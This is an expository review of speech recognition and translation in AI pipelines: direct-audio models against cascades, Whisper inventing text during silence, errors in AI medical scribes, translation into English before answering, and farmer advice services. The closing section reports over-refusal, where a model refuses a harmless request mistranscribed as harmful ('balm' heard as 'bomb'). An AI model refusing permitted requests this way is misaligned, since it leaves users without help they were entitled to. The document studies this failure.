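Both of these studies used direct-audio models from one family, and tests of other models have given conflicting results on which approach is better. *GlobeAudio* (Tan and Zhang, 2026) used recordings of natural speech in six languages and found a clear advantage for audio. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly from the recordings and 72.0% from Whisper's transcripts. But the question writers were told to favour information carried by the sound itself, such as tone of voice.

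Many products don't use that information even when they have it. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 28 voice systems on decisions that should depend on how the caller sounds. The median system scored 0.34, the same as a cascade that received only the words.

In two other tests, systems that transcribed the audio first beat most direct-audio models. In *ESCUCHA*, López, Ayala and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 questions about natural Spanish recordings. Whisper with a small language model scored 60.0%, while five of the six direct-audio models scored 49–53% and the sixth, Qwen3-Omni, scored 74.4%. In *Afrispeech Semantics* (2026), Whisper with Qwen2.5-7B beat the direct-audio models at judging whether a statement follows from a medical recording. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the transcript, because the language models also differ.

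Billa did match the language models, and got the opposite result to Jung and Choi under noise. With background chatter as loud as the speech, the strongest Whisper cascade lost 0.5–4.2 points on English classification tasks, while direct-audio models lost 3.9–12.7 points on two of those tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points ahead of the cascade at judging whether a text was positive or negative in clean conditions, but 5.6 points behind in noise. Choi and colleagues also used Whisper and background chatter, so those don't explain the disagreement. The direct-audio models and the tasks differed, and either could be responsible.

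Billa also found that some direct-audio models work much like cascades internally. When Ultravox and its matched cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Removing text information from Ultravox's internal calculations reduced its accuracy to almost zero. A model like this can still lose words as it converts sound into something close to text, which the user never sees.

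More recent models vary just as much. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) tested six models on 354 conversations in each of ten languages. To pass, a model had to meet every requirement, such as following an instruction from several turns earlier. The researchers also had each model transcribe the user's speech and then respond to its own transcript.

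| Conversations passed | Correct transcript | Direct audio | Model's own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 64.0% | 32.4% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 54.4% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9% | 60.2% | 58.8% |

Muse Spark evidently recognized most of the words, since its own transcripts nearly doubled its score. It had difficulty using spoken information later in a conversation, and most of the improvement came from transcribing the earlier turns. Qwen3.8 Omni gained nothing from transcription. The choice between a transcript and direct audio therefore depends on the model, and it may be worth testing whether the same model does better when it transcribes the audio first and then answers from the transcript.

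### Human voices and missing answers

The Korean study used a single synthetic voice, which may have made the cascade look better than it would with real users. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic and human speech in English. The passages were spoken and the questions were written, the reverse of the Korean design. The researchers asked the same 214 questions about synthetic and human readings of the same passages. The recordings didn't contain the answer to 126 of the questions, and the prompt allowed the model to say so.

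The cascade answered 11% of those 126 questions anyway when the voice was synthetic and 66% when it was human. Qwen2-Audio, a direct-audio model, answered 79% and 72% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Because only the cascade used a separate transcription step, the researchers attribute its decline to that step. In their human recordings, for example, Whisper transcribed "Monterey" as "Ontario". Korean speakers might likewise cause more errors than the synthetic voice did, even in a quiet room.

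Direct-audio models also differ in how often they acknowledge missing something. *MSI-Bench* (2026) tested whether they could report information spoken in the background while someone else was talking. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 62.5% to 15.6% as the background voice got quieter. Gemini acknowledged 44% of its misses when the voice was loudest and 6% when it was quietest, while OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2.1 acknowledged 42–56% at every level.

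## Transcripts that contain words nobody said

The recognition errors described so far mostly replace one word with a similar-sounding one, as when "Qing" became "first". Some recognizers also output fluent text that matches nothing in the audio. Most papers call this hallucination, but *invented text* is a plainer name.

Invented text in a transcript can give a model an instruction that the user never gave. For example, a voice assistant might ask "Shall I place the order?" and the user might pause to think. If the recognizer writes "okay" during the pause, the assistant will appear to have permission to place the order.

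### Why a recognizer writes during silence

During a pause or a burst of noise, the audio gives little information about what was said, so a decoder like Whisper's relies mostly on which words usually follow which. The decoder has no symbol for a moment of silence, so it can only add more text or end the transcript. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that Whisper is worst at stopping.

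Training is probably much of the reason. Developers usually cut training recordings into stretches of speech, so a model rarely sees a clip whose correct transcript is empty. Testing on recordings cut this way also hides the problem. Zolkepli searched several audio collections for clips on which Whisper large-v3 wrote words over silence or got stuck repeating itself. The search kept 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which is uncut YouTube audio, but only 0.41% from GigaSpeech, which is podcast and YouTube audio cut to the speech.

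As a safeguard, Whisper estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and its standard software discards the text if that probability is above 60%. However, the estimate comes from the same decoder that writes the text, as Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*. A noise that misleads the decoder may therefore also get past the safeguard.

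### Whisper and speakers with aphasia

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the first large outside test of whether Whisper invents text. They used 13,140 short recordings from interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and people who have it tend to speak slowly, with long pauses.

The researchers transcribed every recording twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tends to change between runs, while correctly transcribed words stay the same, so they looked for pairs of transcripts that differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, because this method misses invented text that was the same both times.

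In one recording, a speaker retelling a story says that a boy was going to "take the umbrella". Whisper transcribed the sentence correctly and then added several more, including the phrases "terror knife" and "he killed a number of people". Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be explicitly harmful. Some contained invented violence or sexual content. Others contained invented names, family relationships or illnesses, or phrases typical of online video, such as "Thank you for watching!"

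Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the control group's recordings. Pauses seem to explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of a recording by someone with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the control group. In a statistical model, invented text was more likely in recordings with a larger share of silence.

OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and when the researchers retested the 187 recordings that December, only 12 still produced invented text. Nine of those 12 were of people with aphasia. The researchers found no comparable inventions when they ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. Their evidence for this was weak, because they had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed, and another recognizer might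 fail on different ones.

The same team compared the six companies' services more fully in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Its transcripts date from October 2023, before the improvements to Whisper. Every service's word error rate was 6–10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. The average rate was 7% for the control group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia, and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words and speak in short sentences. Whisper ranked third of the six for the mildest type of aphasia and last for the most severe.

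Mei and colleagues again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, at a rate of at least 0.9%. Of the 56 cases they confirmed, 53 came from speakers with aphasia, who supplied about 70% of the recordings. Many people with aphasia also find typing difficult, so they may depend on speech recognition more than most users do.

The researchers also asked six people with aphasia how they would like a halting sentence transcribed. All six preferred the version without the fillers, word fragments and repetitions, because it was closest to what they had meant to say. Preprocessing that changes a person's words can therefore bring the text closer to their intent.

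### Other recognizers and other speakers

Accents, like pauses, can lead recognizers to insert words nobody said. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* measured how often this happened in transcripts of 511 recordings of Indian-accented English. The insertion rate was 1.5% for the medium-sized version of Whisper and 9.6% for the larger and newer large-v3. With American accents, large-v3's rate was below 1%. Most of the insertions were words repeated in a loop or grammatical filler, but about 9% changed the meaning. In one case, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". The five recognizers built on large language models all stayed below 3.1% on the same Indian-accented recordings, so a stronger language model does not necessarily mean more invented text.

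Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, showed that recognizers other than Whisper also transcribe words nobody said. They ran four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on recordings of earnings calls and selected the clips on which the transcripts disagreed most. Paid annotators then listened to 3,611 clips and marked any transcribed words that did not correspond to sounds in the audio.

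The share of clips with invented text ranged from 21.4% for a modified version of Whisper to 43.8% for Whisper large-v2. Nvidia's models fell between 30% and 34%. These rates come from deliberately difficult audio and don't measure how often invented text appears in ordinary use.

Most of the invented phrases were short. On average, a recognizer's ten most frequent ones made up 55% of its total. All seven recognizers added "okay" where nobody had said it, and six added "yes", so the false confirmation in the ordering example is quite plausible. Barański and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rate the severity. For most of the recognizers, it rated more than a quarter of the invented phrases as serious distortions of the meaning.

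### Detecting invented text

A transcript can have a low word error rate and still contain invented text. Barański and colleagues found invented text in transcripts with rates as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen. A measure of how natural the text looks is an even worse detector, because invented phrases are often as fluent as real ones.

The best detector tested examines the recognizer's internal calculations as it finishes a transcript. It caught 58.5% of bad transcripts, and 53.9% of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 56.1%. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only about 41%, even though they could compare each transcript with the correct text. Newer models would probably do better at that comparison, but a working product has no correct text to give them.

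Warnings would be even less reliable on ordinary audio, where invented text is rarer. The published figures imply that the detector wrongly flags about 9% of good transcripts. If 1% of transcripts contained invented text and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about one warning in sixteen would be correct. The detector might raise fewer false alarms on clear speech, but it would need to raise far fewer before a product could interrupt the user for every warning.

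### Audio with no speech at all

Two studies from September 2026 tested Whisper on audio where the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli counted everything the model wrote, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala left Whisper's no-speech filter on and counted only the text that got through.

| Audio given to Whisper large-v3 | Clips | No-speech filter | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 42 | Off | 61.9% |
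| Music | 600 | Off | 97.0% |
| Everyday sounds (FSD50K) | 1,168 | Off | 89.9% |
| Everyday sounds (FSD50K) | 8,621 | On | 21.4% |
| Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 800 | On | 44.3% |
| City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 8,732 | On | 76.1% |

These rates are far above the 1.4% that Koenecke and colleagues found, because the Koenecke recordings all contained speech. The rates also vary widely. Both studies took clips from the FSD50K collection, for example, and got 89.9% without the filter and 21.4% with it. They selected different clips, but the filter is the most likely reason for most of the gap. The rates also depend on what researchers count. The first three rows include only output with actual words. If a stray full stop counts too, all three rates rise to 100%. An earlier test, which Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala cite, found some output for 40.3% of its clips.

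A user can't easily tell which of these rates applies to a given product. Zolkepli notes that some companies run Whisper on general-purpose software such as vLLM, which lacks the no-speech filter.

The simplest remedy is a blocklist that deletes common inventions such as "thank you". In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's tests, this lowered the rate for city sounds only from 76.1% to 75.4%. It would also delete a real "thank you". A separate program that finds the speech and passes only those parts to Whisper worked much better. It reduced the average rate across the three collections from 47% to about 5% and rejected none of the clearly read audiobook clips that the researchers used as a check. Faint or halting speech might be harder to find.

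Researchers can also change the recognizer itself so that it invents less text, but it may then ignore real speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found a pattern in Whisper's internal calculations that accompanies invented text, and removed that pattern as the model ran. Removing it for every clip cut the average rate of invented text to below 1%, but Whisper then rejected about 11% of the audiobook clips as containing no speech. When they removed it only for clips that already looked doubtful, the average rate was 4% and Whisper rejected 1–3% of the speech.

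Zolkepli found the same trade-off in a Malay version of Whisper trained to ignore noise. The model wrote words for only 9.3% of the everyday sounds, but it recovered just 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for Whisper large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated, so a user who says "stop, stop, stop" might get no response.

Zolkepli trained Whisper on noise with empty transcripts and on synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to invent. The training data therefore included cases where writing "thank you for watching" would be an error and cases where the phrase was spoken. In the best version, the rate of invented text in a quiet room fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, and the share of real phrases recovered rose to 83%. But that version still wrote words for nearly half the recordings in a harder set of real audio without speech, and its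 transcription across 58 languages became less accurate.

OpenAI's newer recognizers seem to be much better than Whisper. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, reports that in an internal test with background noise and silence, the December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 and about 70% fewer than the earlier GPT-4o-transcribe models. A 90% reduction can still leave a noticeable problem if the original rate was high. For example, if Whisper invented text for half of the clips in some noisy setting, the new model would still do so for one in twenty.

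### Medical scribes

An AI scribe records a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Typically, a speech recognizer produces a transcript and a language model summarizes it, so an error in the note can come from either step. Mei and colleagues cite a 2024 Associated Press report that Nabla, a scribe built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million medical visits.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, all acted, simulated or scripted. AI models first proposed thousands of possible errors in the 565 resulting notes. In two further reviews, models from different companies tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding invented names and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%.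 Two clinicians checked samples and upheld 32 of the 33 errors they saw.

The percentage depends heavily on how strict the review is. Given the same evidence, the same model confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors in a sample under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard, so the kinds of error are more informative than the total.

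Some of the errors clearly arose in the summary. In one consultation the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided against it, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as treatment given. Two scribes also documented physical examinations for consultations held by telephone, including one in which the clinician had said that an examination was impossible. A perfect transcript would not have prevented these errors, because the summarizing model had to recognize that a later remark cancelled an earlier one, or that a symptom the patient described was not something the doctor had observed.

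The test also helps separate speech recognition errors from summarization errors, because Scribe A received written transcripts while B and C received audio. Speech recognition therefore can't explain any of A's errors. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), an essay about the study, reports that 21.3% of A's notes contained an error, compared with 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Reviewers recorded 53 instances of A omitting a diagnosis that the doctor had stated. Recognition errors may account for some of the gap between A and the other two, but the products also summarize differently, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors came from recognition.

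There is less evidence from real patients. According to SmarterArticles, doctors at UC Davis Health in California reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes from 2024 and judged that 19 (5.3%) contained errors that would pose a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. Omissions were the most common error, ahead of invented content.

Doctors' own notes contain invented content too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company that found it in 20% of doctors' notes and 31% of the company's AI notes for the same visits. Healthwatch, England's patient watchdog, considers it unclear whether AI scribes make records more or less accurate overall. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (Healthwatch, 2026) reports on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 accounts that members of the public chose to send in. The accounts can't show how common errors are, but several describe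 mistakes that the patient noticed and the staff had missed. One patient with a communication disability wrote that the note "isn't my recollection of events or what I intended to say".

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes other cases from Healthwatch. One scribe replaced a drug with another that had a similar name, which looks like a recognition error. Another left out an instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication, which is more likely to be a summarization error. A third note included an instruction to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. A fourth omitted the word "null" from a test result of "null demyelination", leaving the patient with an apparent diagnosis of nerve damage. Either recognition or summarization could have caused the last two errors, and finding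 out which would require the recording or the transcript as well as the note.

In England, the main safeguard is the clinician. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to check a scribe's notes and letters before adding them to a patient's record, and makes them responsible for keeping the record correct. But errors are easy to miss in a fluent note, especially omissions.

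The products themselves face less scrutiny. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) explains that NHS England's list of scribe suppliers relies on companies to certify their own compliance with its safety and data standards. Stanciuc reported in August 2026 that 27 scribes were in use in England and that the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, had not classified them as medical devices, a status that would require evidence of safety before use. Healthwatch has asked regulators for national standards on how staff should check the scribes' notes and where patients can report errors.

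## Translating a question into English first

Many AI systems translate a user's question into English before the language model reads it, then translate the answer back, and the user may never find out. Developers do this because models learn mostly from English text. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) point out in *BYOL* that people speak more than 7,000 languages, but fewer than a hundred have enough text online to make much difference to a model's training. About 90% of the text in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers train on, comes from twenty languages. A model that can answer a question correctly in English may therefore get it wrong in Telugu or Yoruba.

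The reference material is often in English too. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and India whose builders found that most good, current farming guidance exists only in English. The system therefore has to change languages somewhere between the farmer's question and those documents.

### One prompt, three procedures

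*Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) divides a prompt into four parts. The *instruction* explains the task, the *context* is the material to work on, the *examples* are sample inputs with correct answers, and the *output* is what the model has to write. For example, a farmer might paste a Hindi leaflet about rice into an app and ask how far apart to plant the rice. The app would add an instruction and two sample questions with answers.

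| Part of the prompt | Pre-translation | Direct inference | Selective pre-translation (one version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction: "Answer from the leaflet" | English | Hindi | English |
| Context: the leaflet and the question | English | Hindi | Hindi |
| Examples | English | Hindi | Hindi |
| Output | English, then translated into Hindi | Hindi | Hindi |

With *pre-translation*, a translation system turns the whole prompt into English, the model answers in English, and the system translates the answer into Hindi. If the farmer spells the Hindi word for paddy "dhan" instead of "dhaan", the system may translate it as "money". Collis and colleagues saw this error in systems from Google and from Bhashini, India's national language platform. Because the model receives only the translation, it gets a question about how far apart to plant money, although the leaflet might help it infer the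 intended meaning.

With *direct inference*, the model reads the Hindi question and answers in Hindi. No translator can introduce an error, but the model has to understand Hindi well and may reason less reliably in it.

*Selective pre-translation* translates only some parts of the prompt. In the version shown, the developers can write and check the English instruction in advance, and the farmer's own words reach the model unchanged. Other versions translate the context but not the instruction, so selective translation doesn't always protect what the user wrote.

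### Which parts to translate

Mondshine and colleagues tested every combination of English and the original language across the parts of a prompt. A prompt without examples has three parts, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, and a prompt with examples has four, which gives 2⁴ = 16. They ran all 24 on four tasks: answering questions from a passage, listing the names in a text, summarizing news, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The tests covered 35 languages, about eleven per task, with 250 items per language. They used Google Translate for the translations, and most of the results are for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

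The best combination beat full pre-translation in 92% of the languages and direct inference in 90%. For questions in Telugu, it scored an F1 of 0.53, compared with about 0.15 with full pre-translation and 0.17 with direct inference. The gains were smaller in German, where the best combination scored 0.85 and the other two about 0.78 and 0.72.

These percentages make selective translation look better than it is. The researchers picked the best of 24 combinations for each language after seeing the scores. Full pre-translation and direct inference were among the 24, so the winner could never score below either of them. A fairer test would choose the combination on one set of questions and score it on another. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this by testing one fixed version of selective translation on exam questions in ten languages. It scored 83.7%, compared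 with 84.0% for translating everything.

When the task was to answer from a passage or list names, scores were clearly higher with the context in its original language. Both tasks require the model to copy words from the text. If the model reads the text in English, it answers in English, and the answer must then be translated back and match the original wording. Some of the loss may therefore come from correct answers whose wording changed in translation. For summaries and for judging pairs of sentences, the language of the context made almost no difference on average.

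The best choice also depends on the model. In *How and Where to Translate?* (Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), five small models sorted user requests into categories such as "set a reminder". The 6,000 French and 6,000 Hindi requests stayed in their original language while the language of the surrounding prompt varied. Putting the entire prompt into French raised the accuracy of BLOOMZ-7b1, a model trained for many languages, from 18.6% to about 21%, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B from 28.6% to about 19%. These models are now old, so developers can't rely on the results to choose a model or prompt language, but testing each new model separately is probably still worthwhile.

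### Choosing a procedure for each question

If neither procedure is always better, a system could choose between them for each question. Wu and colleagues built a small program, or *router*, that runs both procedures, compares the results, and predicts which answer is correct. They trained it on questions that exactly one procedure had answered correctly. The router relied most on how much the wording of the native and translated versions overlapped.

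The main test used DeepSeek-V3.1 and Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In the table, the ceiling is the share of questions that at least one procedure got right, which is the best score any router could achieve.

| Language | Direct inference | Pre-translation | Router | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% | 86.8% | 90.5% |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 89.1% |
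| Korean | 36.1% | 84.8% | 84.9% | 89.5% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 85.3% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% | 63.7% | 72.8% |
| Average of all ten | 72.5% | 81.7% | 82.3% | 88.3% |

The router did only 0.6 points better than always translating, less than a tenth of the possible gain, and it has to generate two answers to every question. Asking the model itself to choose takes less compute, but it did worse than always translating (82.8% against 84.0% in a separate comparison).

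The amount of training text in a language was a much better guide to how much translation helped. Translation made almost no difference for Chinese but added more than 22 points for Yoruba. Korean is a strange exception, and leaving it out cuts the average gap between the two procedures from 9.2 points to 4.9. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little Korean. But in their separate comparison, a Korean prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 77.6%, while the plain Korean prompt scored 36.7%. That looks more like a problem with the plain prompt than a lack of Korean training text.

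Translation helped most where the translations were worst. It beat direct inference by about 14 points on the tenth of questions with the poorest translations, compared with about 9 points overall. Poor translations come mainly from languages with little available text, and models also do worst when they read questions directly in those languages, so even a rough English translation can improve their answers.

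The choice of test also favours translating into English first. Global-MMLU consists largely of exam questions translated from English, so translating them back gives something close to the original. A farmer's question in Hindi has no English original, so translating it lacks this advantage.

### What the English version leaves out

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions. The questions are in 14 languages, and most began in languages other than English. One requires the model to recognize a late-August festival in China and know which flowers suit it. The question writers left out explicit hints about the culture involved, so a model often has to work out the place from the wording.

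Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, answered 44.48% of the questions correctly in their original languages and 36.40% in English translation, a difference of 8.08 points, or about 211 questions. Some of the questions were already in English, so the loss on the others must have been slightly larger. Gross translation errors are an unlikely explanation, because people checked GPT-4o's translations. Lin and colleagues suspect that the original language carries cultural context that translation weakens. English search terms may also have found fewer local pages. The comparison used only one model, and language is an unusually important clue in these questions. Naming the user's country in the English prompt might recover part of the loss.

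*VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026), a set of Telugu quiz questions, includes one that asks for "our country's first satellite". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the Telugu version correctly with Aryabhata, India's first satellite. When given an accurate human translation into English, it answered Sputnik, because the English no longer made clear which country "our" referred to.

English grammar also leaves out distinctions that other languages require. A Spanish speaker might ask an assistant, "Escríbele a mi jefa que estoy enferma". A good translation is "Write to my boss that I'm ill", but the Spanish also shows that the boss and the user are both women. If the assistant drafts the message in English and a translator turns it into Spanish, it may use the masculine *enfermo*. The translator also has to choose between the familiar *tú* and the polite *usted*, because English has only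 "you". In Spain, *podéis* addresses a group and *puedes* addresses one person, but both become "you can" in English.

The translator may also have to supply a subject that the speaker left out. The Japanese request "Kyanseru shita ka kakunin shite" means "Check whether someone cancelled", but it leaves out who. If the translator writes "Check whether I cancelled" and the user meant a colleague, the assistant looks up the wrong person's booking.

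A system can check for some of these losses by translating the English back and comparing it with the original. Zamir and colleagues use a similar round trip, starting and ending in English, to rate translation systems. A round trip would probably catch a translator writing "money" instead of "paddy", but it would miss many of the grammatical errors. Turkish uses *o* for both "he" and "she", so if the translator wrongly writes "he", translating back gives *o* again and the comparison shows no error.

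### Languages a model barely knows

Direct inference hardly works for some languages. Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft estimate that a model can't properly learn a language with fewer than about five million words of usable web text. One such language is Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. The team trained a dedicated translation system for it on parliamentary records from Nunavut, news articles and children's books. They scored its translations into English by BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The system scored 32.8, compared with 29.2 for Microsoft's commercial translator and 14.8 for GPT-5.

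The researchers then gave three OpenAI models exam questions that experts had translated into Inuktitut. The models' accuracy was less than half of what it was in English. Translating the questions into English first raised it by 14.6 points for GPT-4o, 14.4 for GPT-4.1 and 11.5 for GPT-5. This recovered only part of the loss, and the test again favours translation because the questions were originally in English. The gain is still large, though, and Inuktitut speakers have no good alternative yet, so a translation that loses a politeness marker is much better for them than a model that can't interpret the question.

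When more text in a language is available, developers can train a model further on it. Zamir and colleagues did this with small models for Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and for Māori. Their Chichewa model with four billion parameters averaged 50.9 on a set of Chichewa tests, slightly above the 49.9 of an unmodified Gemma 3 model about seven times its size. Much of the training text was English that they had translated into Chichewa. Errors in that text affect what the model learns in general, but they don't change the words of a particular user's request.

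### A spoken question in Telugu

A spoken question may go through speech recognition and then translation, and either step can introduce errors. Akkiraju and colleagues measured both, using 2,001 spoken questions from Telugu quiz videos on YouTube, along with correct transcripts and human translations into English. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each answer from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (fully correct). On a sample, its grades agreed fairly well with those of native speakers but were slightly stricter.

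The ranges below cover two speech recognizers, two translation systems, or the four ways of pairing them.

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Telugu text | 3.63 | 2.55 | 1.41 |
| English translation by people | 3.52 | – | – |
| English translation by machine | 2.74–3.05 | 2.45–2.67 | 2.08–2.21 |
| Telugu transcript | 3.09–3.40 | 2.22–2.34 | – |
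| Transcript, then translated by machine | 2.44–2.80 | 2.12–2.45 | 1.76–1.96 |

Gemini's average score fell by only 0.11 points when people translated the questions into English, but by 0.58 or 0.89, depending on the system, when software did. Most of the loss with software therefore came from translation errors, not from the switch to English. Even with human translations, Gemini did worse on 18.8% of the questions and better on 16.5%, changes that largely offset each other in the average. For example, it answered a Telugu question about the study of soil with "geology", but correctly answered "pedology" in English. Machine translation lowered scores most on questions about culture, where Gemini's score fell from 3.76 to 2.42 with the weaker system.

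Standard translation scores did little to predict this. The two systems had almost the same BLEU score, 37.2 and 36.9, but the one with the higher score led to worse answers. Like word error rate, BLEU gives about the same weight to a small word that changes the question as to one that doesn't.

Llama scored only 1.41 on perfect Telugu text and did better on English translations of faulty transcripts. Transcribing and translating a question can therefore make it usable for a model that doesn't understand Telugu, even though the same steps damage it for a model that does. Gemma 3 27B fell in between, as one translation system raised its score and the other lowered it.

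The losses from transcription and translation are roughly additive. Transcription by the better recognizer lowered Gemini's score by 0.23 points, translation by the weaker system lowered it by 0.89, and both together lowered it by 1.12. In the other three pairings, the combined loss was about equal to the sum of the separate losses or smaller.

Speech recognition, the first step, garbles some questions completely. One speaker asked what causes ringworm, and the recognizer produced a sentence that means roughly "Is Samar caused by hunting?" With no translation involved, Gemini answered "fungus" from the correct text and "heat" from the recognizer's version.

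Gemini scored 3.28 when given the Telugu audio directly. This was better than any chain that included translation, but slightly worse than when it read the better recognizer's Telugu transcript. Gemini also made recognition errors. When asked for the state fruit of Telangana, it named a festival, apparently because the Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound alike.

### Advice services for farmers

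Chains like this are already in use. Collis and colleagues describe five services developed between 2023 and 2025 in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, most of which use a translator to pass questions to an English-language model. In one walk-through, a bean farmer in Embu County phones and asks in Swahili when to plant.

1. A speech recognizer transcribes the question.
2. A translation system puts it into English.
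3. The service identifies the crop and fetches a weather forecast.
4. The language model finds planting advice for beans in a collection of documents and writes an answer.
5. The translation system puts the answer into Swahili, and a synthetic voice reads it out, five to eight seconds after the farmer asked.

The farmer hears only the final answer, not the transcript or translation used to produce it. In one Hindi-language case, a user asked about mushrooms, pronouncing the English word as "mushraum". The speech recognizer transcribed it as "machchharon", which the translator correctly rendered as "mosquitoes", so the service searched for the wrong thing and gave an irrelevant answer. A farmer would probably notice that mistake, but advice about the wrong pesticide would be harder to recognize as an error.

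*Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports many such confusions at FarmerChat, one of the five services. The non-profit Digital Green runs FarmerChat and has answered millions of farmers' questions through it. In Hindi recordings, the recognizers often transcribed *davā* (medicine or pesticide) as *dāvā* (claim), and the word for fertilizer as a word for food. A language model judged that one commercial recognizer's transcripts lost the farmer's point in 6% of the clips with little noise and 10% of the noisiest. The live service treats every transcript as if the farmer had typed it.

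These figures cover recognition only, but translation could make such errors harder to repair. The Hindi words *davā* (pesticide) and *dāvā* (claim) differ by one vowel, so if a farmer's question is transcribed as asking which "claim" to spray, a model reading the Hindi might guess that the farmer meant a pesticide. A model reading the English translation can still recognize that the question is odd, but "claim" and "pesticide" look nothing alike, so the clue to the intended word is gone.

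Singh and colleagues reduced the word error rate by 16–23% with three commercial recognizers, mainly by separating the farmer's voice from other people's. They also built a list of about 18,000 farming terms to repair garbled words. The list does not correct a real word that is wrong only in context, so *dāvā* would probably stay. They did not measure whether the farmers got better answers.

The farmers seem fairly satisfied. Collis and colleagues report a survey of more than 800 users in which the five services had an average net promoter score of 60, compared with a worldwide benchmark of 46 for digital farming services. The score is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who would not. However, the users were better educated than most smallholders, and they never saw the English version of their questions. Those who wouldn't recommend a service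 complained mainly that its information was incomplete or irrelevant. Translation errors may be one cause, but the survey can't separate them from gaps in the documents.

Other builders still choose to translate. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp service that converts questions in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi and other languages into English, because earlier research found that models often reason more reliably in English. For widely used languages, translation is becoming easier to drop. Collis and colleagues note that recent models can read and answer questions in Swahili and Hindi without it, and two of the organizations they worked with built a system that searches Swahili farming documents directly. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes a research chatbot that lets community health workers in rural India practise difficult conversations. Whisper transcribes their Hindi, and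 the transcript goes to GPT-4o untranslated. Speakers of Gikuyu in Kenya or Bhojpuri in Bihar have fewer options, because speech recognizers and translators for their languages often don't work well enough to run a service.

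## Refusals when a request has been translated or transcribed

Preprocessing can make a harmless request look harmful. Many Americans pronounce "balm" and "bomb" almost alike. If someone asks a voice assistant how to make a balm at home and the software transcribes the word as "bomb", the model will probably refuse. Refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful is called *over-refusal*. The user hears only that the assistant can't help, and would learn of the mistake only if the assistant repeated the request before refusing it.

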